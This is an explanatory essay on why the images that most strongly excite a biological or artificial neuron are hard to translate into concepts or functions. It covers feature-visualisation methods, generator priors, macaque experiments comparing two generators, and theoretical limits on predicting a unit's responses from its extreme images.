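# Why the images a neuron prefers are hard to translate into concepts or functions

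## What a preferred image is and what it is asked to explain

A preferred image is an image that excites a chosen neuron very strongly. The neuron can be a nerve cell in the visual system of an animal or a person, or a unit in an artificial neural network that processes images. Researchers who study either kind look for preferred images to learn what a neuron does, and the image is often the first clue they can get. If a neuron responds most strongly to a picture of a dog, concluding that it is a "dog neuron" that helps the network recognise dogs takes several inferences, each of which can fail.

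### Neurons, activations and receptive fields

A neuron in an artificial network is a small calculation. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the values of the pixels, and each later layer takes in the activations of the one before. In the last layer of an image classifier, each neuron stands for one possible answer, such as "volcano" or "bell pepper". Training sets the weights automatically from examples. Nobody decides beforehand what a neuron in the middle layers should respond to, so this has to be worked out after training.

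Most networks in this field are convolutional, which means they apply the same sets of weights at every position of the image. Each set produces a map of activations, called a channel. When researchers refer to a neuron (or unit) in such a network, they usually mean the channel, with its map reduced to one number.

A nerve cell sends out brief electrical impulses, and experimenters commonly count the impulses it sends after a picture appears. That count is also called an activation here.

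A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual input that can influence it. For a cell in the brain, this is a patch of the retina or the corresponding patch of the scene. For an artificial neuron, it is the set of pixels that feed into it through earlier layers. Receptive fields generally get larger in later layers, and the patterns that drive a neuron can get more complicated as they do.

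### From slits of light to the "Halle Berry" neuron

The practice of describing cells by the stimuli they prefer goes back to work on cats. In the early 1950s, Stephen Kuffler found that cells in the cat's retina respond well to small spots of light. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, whom he mentored, applied his procedure to the visual cortex. *Recounting the impact of Hubel and Wiesel* (Wurtz, 2009) describes this procedure as looking for the stimulus that will activate each cell the experimenter comes across. At first, the cortical cells did not respond to spots. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that in 1958, after several hours on one cell, Hubel and Wiesel slid a black dot into their instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun".

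*Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) reports thorough studies of forty-five cells, each observed for two to nine hours. One cell responded weakly to a spot of light one degree wide in the centre of its receptive field and not at all to a spot large enough to cover the whole field. A narrow vertical slit of light drove the cell strongly, but the same slit turned to the horizontal had no effect. Mapping the field showed that light on a central strip excited the cell and light on the flanks to either side inhibited it, so the vertical slit worked because it filled the strip and missed the flanks, whereas the horizontal one crossed a little of the strip and much of the flanks. With this map, one could work out, at least roughly, how the cell would respond to other stimuli, but a preferred image on its own does not come with such a map.

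Further along the visual pathway, neuroscientists found cells that preferred faces, bodies or places. The most famous case comes from outside the visual cortex. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight epilepsy patients in whom surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient first saw about ninety pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, and in a later session saw three to eight variants of whatever had produced a response. Of 993 units (single cells, or small groups that the electrode could not separate), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these responded to different views of the same person or thing. One cell in the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing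 of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and her written name, but not to other images of Catwoman.

Quian Quiroga told Scientific American that this neuron was responding to "the abstract concept of Halle Berry" and not to any particular visual feature. The paper is more cautious and denies having shown that single cells code for only one thing. It argues that a half-hour session can cover only a tiny part of all possible stimuli, so if each cell had just one trigger, the team would have been unlikely to find it so quickly. Each cell may therefore represent more than one class of images. The odds were somewhat better than this suggests, since the team chose some of the pictures after interviewing the patient and most of the units responded to none of them. But eight of the 51 did respond to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object, as the argument would lead one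 to expect.

### How machine learning took the idea over

Researchers had long been able to inspect a neural network's first layer directly. Each weight there belongs to a pixel, so a neuron's weights can be laid out as a picture. This doesn't work for deeper neurons, because their weights belong to other neurons. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) proposed to characterise a deeper neuron by the input that excites it most, which they thought could be a good "first-order representation" of what the neuron does. They compared this approach to the study of single cells in the brain and added that both have limitations.

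The proposal holds exactly in the first layer. Apart from a constant, the activation of a neuron there (before the final simple function) is a weighted sum of the pixels, a(x) = w · x, where x is the image and w the weights. Among all images of the same overall strength, the one that maximises this sum has pixels proportional to the weights. The preferred image therefore gives the weights up to a scale factor, which is enough to calculate how the neuron ranks any other images. Deeper neurons are not linear in this way, so their preferred images are not guaranteed to provide this information.

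There are two ways to obtain a preferred image. The older and simpler one is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, rank them by how strongly they activate the chosen neuron, and keep the top few, commonly nine, as the neuron's most-activating natural images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out several drawbacks in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. The collection may not contain the most informative pictures. A photograph also contains many things at once, so if a neuron responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, one cannot tell whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Finally, someone still has to work out what the top photographs have in common.

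The other way is to make the image. Erhan and colleagues called the procedure activation maximisation, and its bare objective fits on one line:

x* = argmax a(x)

Here a(x) is the activation of the chosen neuron when the network receives the image x, and "argmax" means the image, out of all possible images, for which that activation is largest. No one can try all possible images, so the usual procedure is gradient ascent, a form of hill-climbing:

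1. Choose a neuron in a trained network and freeze the network's weights.
2. Start from an image of random pixel values.
3. Run the image through the network and calculate the gradient, which gives for each pixel how much the activation would rise or fall if that pixel's value went up slightly.
4. Change every pixel by a small amount in the direction that raises the activation: new x = x + ε · ∂a/∂x, where ε is the size of the step.
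5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the activation stops growing, reaches a set threshold or has had a set number of steps.

Training a network uses the same calculus but adjusts the weights instead of the images. Erhan and colleagues also rescaled the image after every step to match the average strength of the images in their data. Without a limit like this, the procedure could raise a linear neuron's activation indefinitely just by increasing the contrast.

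Hill-climbing finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest one. Erhan and colleagues started from nine different random images for each neuron and were surprised that most of the runs ended in roughly the same pattern. But they used tiny images, handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12. With patches of 20 by 20, the runs no longer converged on one solution, and the team wrote that expecting a simple picture of a deep neuron was perhaps unrealistic as images grow. With photographs of ordinary size, maximizing the neuron's activation alone tends to produce something close to noise, so later researchers added constraints to make the results easier to interpret.

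Making preferred images by optimisation, rather than finding them in a collection of photographs, is known as feature visualization. *Feature Visualization* (2017) argues that this technique separates what causes a neuron to respond from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. The article also acknowledges an advantage of photographs, which can show what excites a neuron moderately or slightly, while a synthesised image normally shows one extreme.

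### Digital twins and image-text models

Gradient ascent needs the weights of every connection between the image and the neuron. These are available for an artificial network but not for a living brain, where recording time is also limited. In practice, neuroscientists chose their stimuli by a mixture of intuition, earlier findings and luck, according to *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020). The XDream method doesn't use gradients. An image generator produces candidates, the experimenters show them to a macaque while recording from a neuron in its visual cortex, and a genetic algorithm creates the next candidates from those that activated the neuron most strongly.

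Another way around the obstacle is a digital twin, an artificial network that predicts how particular recorded neurons will respond to any image. Because the twin is an artificial network, researchers can run gradient ascent on it, then show the resulting images to the animal to test whether the real neuron responds as predicted. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues built their twin from three convolutional layers shared by all the recorded neurons, followed by a separate linear readout for each. In the mouse experiments in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, the twin learned from the responses of thousands of neurons to 5,100 natural images.

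*Inception in visual cortex*, the preprint by Walker and colleagues, reports that the synthesised images drove their real target cells significantly better than the comparison stimuli did. One of the researchers told Medical Xpress (2019) that certain neurons early in cortical processing preferred checkerboards or sharp corners, rather than the simple edges the team had expected from the textbook account.

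A twin can be tested on far more images than an animal can be shown, over a million per neuron in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*. But its responses are predictions, as that paper acknowledges, and the results include only neurons whose responses the twin predicts well enough. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of monkeys, kept only neurons for which predicted and measured responses to new images correlated above 0.4. This is a low threshold, since a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in a neuron's responses. In the primary visual cortex (V1), 84% of the recorded neurons passed, but in V4, an area further along the pathway, only 52% did. Synthesised images pose an extra difficulty because they can look quite unlike the photographs the twin learned from. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts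 response to new stimulus types* offers some encouragement, because its model of mouse visual cortex, trained on natural video, also accurately predicted responses to noise patterns and still images.

Image-text models, the best known of which is OpenAI's CLIP, learn from captioned pictures to place images and text in one mathematical space, where a picture lies close to the sentences that fit it. Researchers can use these models to measure how well a phrase matches a neuron's preferred images without asking a person.

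### Image, feature, concept and role

Someone who looks at a neuron's preferred image and says what the neuron is for can easily confuse four things: the image itself, the feature that makes the neuron respond, the concept a person names, and the neuron's functional role. The functional role is what the neuron's activity contributes to later processing and to the output.

Suppose someone who has never heard of smoke alarms wants to know what one does, and has a photograph of the kitchen taken when the alarm's sensor gave its highest reading. It shows a toaster, two black slices of bread and a haze in the air. The photograph corresponds to a neuron's preferred image, and the feature is whatever in the scene drove the sensor. In a common type of alarm, this is particles in the air that scatter light, but an observer could easily conclude that the sensor detects heat or bread. *Feature Visualization*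 describes the same problem in an image classifier. A synthesised image for one neuron looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When further images for that neuron were made to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but all had a texture like fur. The photographs that activated the neuron included one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to fur.

An observer can correctly identify the feature a neuron responds to and still struggle to name it. A concept is a property or kind of thing that people can name and recognise in new images, and a feature may not coincide with one. "Fire", for example, is an inaccurate name for what a smoke alarm detects, because steam from a kettle can set it off and a clean gas flame may not. In visual cortex, a single neuron may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, according to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with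 object and texture manifolds*. Such neurons may pick up fragments of pattern that recur across objects and that people find hard to define. The right name can also depend on what the person whose neuron is recorded believes the images show. Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded a small group of cells that responded to photographs of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. An observer with only the photographs would have looked for a shape that the two buildings share, but the patient thought both were the Sydney Opera House, and the cells also responded to the words "Sydney Opera".

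Even if we correctly identify what the sensor detects as "smoke", we still don't know what effect it has. In a flat, it wakes people who are asleep. In an office block, the same sensor may close the fire doors and stop the lifts. If someone has cut the wire behind it, it does nothing, though its readings are the same. The effect depends on the wiring beyond the sensor, which a photograph of the kitchen can't show. Similarly, a neuron that responds to fur may supply evidence for "dog" or against "car", or have almost no effect on the answer. To find out, researchers have to follow its outgoing connections or interfere with it, for instance by switching it off (ablation) and seeing what changes.

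## How the method of synthesis shapes the picture

To identify a feature from a synthesised image, one needs to know which parts of the image come from the neuron and which come from the procedure that made it. The procedure contributes a good deal, so researchers who study the same neuron with different settings can get quite different pictures. The most recognisable picture isn't always the most informative about the neuron.

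### Why optimisation alone produces noise

Activation maximisation without constraints produces near-noise made up of fine, speckled patterns. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues includes one such image for the "bell pepper" neuron in the last layer of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but people can't see a pepper in it.

One reason is the number of possible images. CaffeNet takes in 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, which makes about 155,000 numbers, and almost every combination of values looks like nothing at all. Training only adjusts the network's responses to photographs, so a neuron can respond strongly to some of these other images without making the network any worse at its task. The design of the networks also contributes. Many layers skip positions in the image or merge neighbouring ones, and according to *Feature Visualization*,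 each of these layers leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which hill-climbing then adds to the image. *Feature Visualization* describes the effect as not fully understood, but closely connected with adversarial examples, which are photographs changed slightly so that a network mislabels them, for example by labelling a school bus "ostrich".

Researchers usually call these patterns noise, but the neuron responds to them. An essay on the website of Explainable Intelligent Systems argues that nobody has conclusively shown that classifiers ignore such patterns in ordinary photographs. If classifiers use them, a method that removes the patterns also removes part of what the neuron detects.

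### Adding a penalty

To get pictures that people can interpret, researchers subtract a penalty from the activation:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here R(x) is a penalty that is large for images the researcher considers unnatural, and λ sets how much it counts. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is therefore high for speckle and low for smooth areas. Suppose a speckled image gives an activation of 50 and has a penalty of 30, while a smooth image gives an activation of 30 and has a penalty of 5. With λ = 0.5, the speckled image scores higher, at 35 against 27.5. If the researcher raises λ to 1, the smooth image scores higher, at 25 against 20, even though the neuron is the same.

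*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites this objective in terms of probability. The image that maximises a(x) − λR(x) is also the peak of a distribution proportional to exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x)). The second factor is an image prior, an assumption about which images are likely, and it doesn't depend on the neuron. The resulting picture therefore mixes this assumption with the neuron's preference. For instance, a total-variation penalty tends to produce pictures that are too smooth, whatever the neuron responds to.

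### Frequency penalties and small shifts

Total variation is one of several penalties on high frequencies, meaning detail that changes over a few pixels. Blurring the image slightly after every step has much the same effect. Both methods suppress real edges along with the speckle, because edges also consist of high frequencies. Some researchers instead use a filter that blurs flat areas but spares edges, or blur the gradient rather than the image, so that fine detail can still build up if it persists in the gradient from step to step.

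Another approach is to require that the image still excites the neuron after small changes. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random, so that only patterns that excite the neuron in many slightly different positions can accumulate. This tends to suppress speckle, which often depends on the exact position of its pixels. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of size of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps. *SALVE* (2025), a paper on editing the internal features of networks, still uses random shifts, rotations and rescaling, along with total variation and a penalty on extreme pixel values.

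### Fixing the frequencies in advance

The older methods work poorly on many newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) examined the images that the method from *Feature Visualization* produces for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches. These images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do.

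Their alternative, MACO, relies on the fact that any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations to fine stripes. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. MACO sets the magnitudes to their average over a large collection of photographs and lets the optimisation change only the phases:

φ* = argmax a(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)))

Here, r is the fixed magnitudes, φ is the phases, and F⁻¹ is the operation that adds the waves together into an image. The team fixed the magnitudes because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Since the total strength of the fine waves never changes, speckle can't take over the image, and there is no λ to set. During the optimisation, MACO also crops the image at random and adds a little random noise.

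The constraint lowers activation. Fel and colleagues removed components of MACO on one vision transformer and measured how strongly the resulting images activated their target output neurons. The full method reached an average activation of 5.12. Without the random crops and added noise, activation rose to 11.7, but the images became less natural, moving further from photographs of the corresponding class. The older method showed the same pattern. Its activation was 3.22 with random transformations and 12.4 without them.

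MACO is now a standard choice. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), for example, uses it to make one picture for a group of neurons by maximising the sum of their activations. But photographs don't all have the same magnitudes, and the constraint can be too tight. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) alters a photograph to excite a neuron more strongly. Using MACO with the starting photograph's magnitudes gave somewhat noisier results with less contrast, and the paper suggests that MACO is over-constrained in this setting. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from natural frequencies to reveal what a network has learned, particularly if the network relies on something it shouldn't.

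### Learned generators

Frequency penalties and random shifts mostly affect small-scale texture. Pictures made with them often show scattered pieces of an object, such as several patches of shiny green skin instead of one bell pepper. This could mean the neuron never learned the shape of a whole pepper, or just that adding more skin is the easiest way to raise its activation.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, obtained whole objects by adding a second network, an image generator. This generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. It had learned to do so by reconstructing photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled pictures, out of the activations they caused in CaffeNet. The search now runs over codes instead of pixels:

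y* = argmax [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

G(y) is the image the generator makes from the code y, and ‖y‖ is the size of the code. The team set λ to only 0.005 and also kept each number in the code within its usual range. Most of the constraint comes from G, because the search can only reach images the generator can produce. The resulting pictures were the most realistic made by activation maximisation up to then, with natural colours and complete objects such as table lamps and birds.

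### The lawn mower and the grass

The same paper argues for preferring synthesised images to photographs. A photograph of a lawn mower on grass is as ambiguous as the bird on a branch, but a synthesised image starts without any grass. The optimisation adds only what raises the activation, so if grass appears in the finished picture, as it did for the "lawn mower" neuron, we can be more confident that the neuron has learned to respond to it.

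The argument shows at most that grass contributes to the activation. It doesn't show that the neuron needs grass, since a lawn mower on a garage floor might excite it almost as much. More seriously, the argument assumes that only the neuron's response could have caused the grass to appear. That is roughly true when the optimisation changes pixels one by one, but a generator has learned from photographs. If most of the lawn mowers in those photographs stand on grass, the generator may paint grass around any lawn mower, whether or not the neuron responds to grass. The picture then leaves it unclear whether the grass matters to the activation, just as a photograph would.

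*Feature Visualization* describes this as a trade-off. Weak constraints avoid misleading correlations but produce images that have little connection to the network's normal inputs, while strong constraints produce realistic images but reintroduce those correlations. The strongest constraint is to choose from existing photographs. Fel and colleagues avoided learned generators because they considered it impossible to separate the generator's contribution from that of the network under study.

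Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested for this problem. They trained three new classifiers, each with 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. For the first classifier they cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged them, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. They then used the original generator to make pictures for the output neurons of all three. The pictures for neurons that had learned from altered photographs showed cut-up objects for the first classifier, swapped colours for the second, and washed-out detail for the third.

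This is good evidence that the generator doesn't simply make every picture look natural. But the test only altered shape, colour and sharpness, so it leaves open whether the generator adds grass to a picture of a lawn mower even when grass doesn't affect the neuron's activation. One could check this for a particular picture by replacing the grass with something else and measuring the activation again. The generator also worked best for networks with an architecture like that of CaffeNet, the network used to train it, and its pictures got worse as the architectures became less similar.

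### Diffusion models as priors

Newer methods use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a realistic image in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion produce an image the chosen neurons respond to. Zhou and colleagues object that such a search can only reach images that a prompt can describe, whereas many features are too fine-grained for words. They steer the diffusion model directly, drawing images with a probability proportional to p(x) · exp(βa(x)), where p(x) is how likely the image is under the model, a(x) is the activation, and β sets how much the activation counts.

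They tried this on 100 features of an image network called DINOv3. The features came from a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a model that represents a layer's activity with a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. They adjusted each method to reach about the same activation, on average 16.2 for the new method and 16.5 for MACO. Four people rated how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4, and gave the new method 2.92 and MACO 1.92. So pictures can be more realistic without activating the feature less.

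Another of their experiments shows why this isn't enough. They added a pull towards a fixed text phrase and varied its strength. The feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18, but the content of the images changed a great deal. Something other than the feature therefore determined much of what the images showed, even though all of them counted as preferred images. Without such a phrase, the prior fills in whatever the feature leaves open with things that are common in photographs. Zhou and colleagues accept that a prior based on natural images can favour plausible-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

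*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) combines a diffusion model with another learned generator to make preferred images for brain regions and for units in artificial networks. Zhao and Wang report that their images are more realistic than those from a recent competing method, but we can't tell from an image's realism which parts of it the brain region responds to.

### Tuning the settings until the pictures make sense

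Every method described so far has settings that someone has to choose. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried random combinations of λ, the number of steps and the step size, and kept those that gave the best-looking images, reasoning that the method is meant to produce interpretable pictures. They found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a neuron and how recognisable it was.

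The essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems compares this practice with statistics in psychology. A researcher who tries many analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result hasn't tested a hypothesis, even if that analysis is reasonable. Likewise, if researchers keep changing a method until its pictures look meaningful, they can't cite those pictures as evidence that networks learn features people can understand. The essay treats the pictures as exploratory work, which can suggest what a neuron responds to, but the suggestion needs a separate test.

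Tuning a generator to give sharp, attractive images could easily explain why the pictures for two neurons both look like clean, centred photographs, but not why one shows a candle and the other a lipstick when the settings are the same. MACO has fewer settings, which somewhat reduces the concern about tuning. But Fel and colleagues compared methods partly by how close the pictures come to photographs, and tuning a method to do well on such measures still selects for natural-looking results. The team notes that a picture that reveals a spurious feature might score badly.

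### One recording site, two generators

The most direct way to see what a prior contributes is to keep the neuron the same and change the generator. Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce did this in macaques for *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*. They recorded from V1, V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (posterior IT), which lies further along the visual pathway and contributes to recognising objects. Most recording sites picked up several neurons at once.

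The two generators had very different priors. DeePSim, which Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had used in 2016, tends to produce textures without complete objects when neurons guide it, while BigGAN produces realistic pictures of objects. DeePSim is more flexible and could reproduce arbitrary photographs much more faithfully than BigGAN, which tended to produce an object whatever the target was.

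In each session, one site guided both generators. The monkey viewed a rapid, randomly mixed series of images from the two, each shown for a tenth of a second. As in XDream, the site's firing rates determined the next batch from each generator. Wang and Ponce ran 170 of these paired sessions and kept 154, excluding those that were unstable or too short.

For one site in posterior IT, the search with DeePSim ended with a brown curved surface, while the search with BigGAN began with something like an alpaca and ended with a bird-like creature standing on grass. The final images from the two generators produced similar firing rates, with no significant difference. Someone who had seen only BigGAN's picture might well have called this a bird site. Wang and Ponce think the site responded to a curved edge, which is easy to see in the DeePSim picture and also appears in the bird's neck. If they are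 right, the generator added most of the bird and all of the grass.

The searches did not always succeed. Wang and Ponce counted a search as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its level in the first two batches.

| Area | Object-like images (BigGAN) | Texture-like images (DeePSim) |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| V4 | 20 of 38 (53%) | 37 of 38 (97%) |
| Posterior IT | 65 of 106 (61%) | 67 of 106 (63%) |

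With BigGAN alone, the team would not have found an optimised image for any of the ten V1 sites. At V4 sites where both searches succeeded, BigGAN's final images evoked a lower firing rate, about 78% of each site's maximum compared with 90% for DeePSim's. In posterior IT, the two generators did equally well. The V1 result rests on only ten sessions, but the difference in V4 is large and comes from more data.

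Wang and Ponce got a different result when they ran the same comparison on units in convolutional neural networks. DeePSim's images activated the units more strongly than the more recognisable images did in every layer they tested, including the final layer, where each unit stands for a kind of object.

### How much the paired pictures have in common

If the bird and the brown surface share a curved edge, pictures from the same site should generally resemble each other in some small region. Wang and Ponce tested this in two ways.

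In the first test, the researchers used an artificial network, AlexNet, to describe each part of every image in a session and calculated how well each part predicted the site's firing rate. They identified the AlexNet features that mattered in the most predictive region and correlated them between the two generators. The median correlation was 0.13 for pairs from the same site and 0.004 for pairs from different sites. The second test compared the final images as a whole, using another network's activations, and the average similarity was 0.414 for the same site and 0.397 for different sites.

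Both differences are statistically significant, so the pairs have more in common than expected by chance. But the effects are very small. A correlation of 0.13 means the features that mattered with one generator account for less than 2% of the variation in those that mattered with the other. The gap in image similarity is 0.017, about a fifth of the spread between individual pairs. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen pair from the same site would be more alike than a randomly chosen mismatched pair only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

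A small shared feature would barely affect a comparison of whole images, which may explain the second result. It explains the first less easily, because that test concentrates on the region that matters. The images may clearly share a feature at some sites, as in the bird example, and share little or nothing at others. Correlations for the same site ranged from −0.18 to 0.60. Wang and Ponce favour shared local features as the general explanation, but they allow that superposition, in which one neuron helps represent several unrelated things, may also play a role. Most sites included several cells, so different cells may have driven the two searches.

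Equal average firing rates can also hide differences in the timing of responses. In posterior IT, DeePSim's images produced the stronger response from 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN's images produced the stronger response from about 110 milliseconds. These differences largely cancelled out in the average that guided the search. Pairs of images whose responses differed more in timing also tended to look less alike.

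Wang and Ponce recommend using several generators, so that researchers don't mistake features that one generator tends to produce for features the neuron prefers. If grass appears with one generator but not with another whose images excite the neuron equally, the neuron's response probably doesn't depend on grass. Finding what the response does depend on is harder, because the pictures from a typical site have so little measurable content in common.

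## Why the strongest response does not reveal the other responses

Even if researchers could remove everything the prior added to a preferred image, the image would show only what makes the neuron respond most strongly. Most photographs excite a neuron moderately, slightly or not at all. To describe how a neuron responds to them, researchers need to know how its response changes as the image changes. Neurons whose responses change in very different ways can have the same preferred image.

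### Two units that peak at the same image

Imagine very simple images that can contain only two things, a bright spot and a dark disc behind it. Let e be the strength of the spot and d the strength of the disc, each running from 0 (missing) to 1 (full strength). With both at full strength, the image looks like an eye, a dark pupil with a glint of light in it. Two units respond to these images as follows:

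f = 0.9e + 0.1d

g = 0.1e + 0.9d

| Image | e | d | Activation of f | Activation of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spot only | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Disc only | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Spot and disc ("eye") | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A street lamp at night, a bright spot without a disc, gives 0.9 for f and 0.1 for g. Activation maximisation doesn't reveal this difference, because it produces the eye for both units, and both reach an activation of 1. Looking for the image that excites them least doesn't help either, because both give 0 for a blank image. Anyone who saw only these two images would have no reason to think the units differ, and would probably call both eye detectors.

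Neither f nor g needs an eye to activate. A third unit, h = e × d, does, since its activation is 0 unless the spot and the disc are both present. Like f and g, h has its maximum of 1 at the eye and gives 0 for the blank image. "Eye detector" would be a fair name for h but a poor one for f and g, even though all three units give the same responses to these two images.

The preferred image of a neuron in a network's first layer does give its weights, but only because the comparison is limited to images of the same overall strength. If the example had the same restriction, so that e² + d² had to equal 1, f would peak at an almost pure spot (e ≈ 0.99, d ≈ 0.11) and g at an almost pure disc. Instead, each feature has its own maximum, so the optimisation can turn both up fully whatever the sizes of the weights, as long as they are positive. Pixels have maximum values too, because nothing on a screen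 is brighter than white.

Limiting the overall strength works only for units that add up their inputs. Under the same limit, h and the unit (e + d)/2 both peak where e and d are each about 0.71. But for a spot without a disc, h gives 0 and (e + d)/2 gives 0.5.

### What the two extremes can guarantee

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved that the problem is general. They imagine an observer with better information than researchers have in practice, namely the image that truly excites a unit most, the image that truly excites it least, and both activations:

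Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

The observer then uses a rule, which the paper calls a decoder, to predict the activation for every other image from these four items. The decoder can be a program or a person's judgement, because the proofs don't depend on how it works. Its error is the largest gap between the predicted and actual activation for any image.

Proposition 1 describes a strategy that needs no pictures. An observer who always guesses the value halfway between f_min and f_max is never wrong by more than half the range. For the units above, the observer would guess 0.5 every time and never be off by more than 0.5.

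Theorem 1 states that no decoder can guarantee anything better. Take any decoder and any unit from one of several broad classes of functions. The same class contains another unit with exactly the same four items, for which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range on some image. The proof constructs two such units:

1. Blend the least exciting image gradually into the most exciting one.
2. Let the first unit stay at its minimum until the halfway point of the blend and then climb to its maximum.
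3. Let the second unit climb to its maximum by the halfway point and then stay there.
4. At the halfway point, the first unit is at the minimum and the second at the maximum. The observer has the same four items for both and must make the same prediction, which is therefore wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, in which the observer only has to say whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The observer still cannot do this for the same two units, because at the halfway point the correct answer is "minimum" for one and "maximum" for the other.

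The observer might predict better if they knew something about the unit in advance, so Geirhos and colleagues considered a series of assumptions about it. In the table, "no" means that the two extremes and the assumption together don't guarantee a correct prediction.

| What the observer knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation, exactly or approximately? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
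|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It belongs to a network trained to minimise its error | No | No |
| Its activation changes at no more than a known rate, L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of flat pieces joined together (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| Raising any input always pushes it the same way (monotonic) | No | No |
| It curves upwards everywhere (convex) | No | No |
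| It is a weighted sum plus a constant (affine), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Some assumptions about a unit help a little, but not enough to reveal its other responses. If the unit is convex, the guaranteed error falls from half the range to a quarter at best. A known limit on the unit's rate of change helps if it is so tight that the unit must climb almost steadily from its minimum to its maximum.

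Affine units with one input are an exception because their activation follows a straight line, which two known points determine. Every possible image then lies on the line between the two extreme images, but with two inputs, most images lie off it. The units f and g agree for every image in which the spot and the disc are equally strong, so both give 0.5 for an eye faded to half strength. From the two extremes, the observer can infer the responses to these faded eyes, but not to a spot on its own. A photograph has over a hundred thousand inputs, and almost all images of that size lie off the line between any two of them.

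The example with f and g also shows that a step in the proof is wrong. According to the proof, one can recover an affine unit with two inputs exactly whenever its minimum is at (0,0), because the minimum gives the constant. In the example, the minimum gives the constant, 0, and the maximum gives the sum of the two weights, 1, but the individual weights remain unknown. The negative result therefore covers more cases than the paper claims.

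Using several photographs instead of one synthesised image still doesn't establish how a neuron responds to other images. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently, even close to those peaks.

### Weighing a worst-case result

The theorems concern what preferred images can guarantee, and don't show that these images usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues grant that people may predict particular units well. In experiments, people who have seen a unit's extreme synthesised images do better than chance at choosing which of two photographs excites it more strongly. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to a match between the observer's habits of interpretation and the particular unit. The same habits would lead to wrong answers for another unit with the same synthesised images, and the researchers know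 of no way to tell beforehand which kind of unit one is looking at.

How often this happens in trained networks is an open question. Training doesn't pick units at random from all possible functions, and it may rarely produce the pairs used in the proofs. But the functions in the proofs are very simple, so there is no obvious reason why training couldn't produce them. The paper doesn't answer the question because doing so would require a far better theory of what training produces than anyone has.

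The measure of error is also severe. It counts only the error on the worst image, which in the proof is a blend of two extreme pictures that nobody would normally show to a network. A unit could therefore respond predictably to nearly every photograph and still count as a failure. But the preferred image still doesn't determine the response to an ordinary photograph, because if nothing restricts the function, the disagreement can occur at any image other than the two extremes. An observer who predicts a unit's responses correctly must also be relying on other information, such as an assumption that a unit that responds to fur in one picture will respond to it in others. That assumption may well be reasonable, but an observer can't confirm it from the preferred image.

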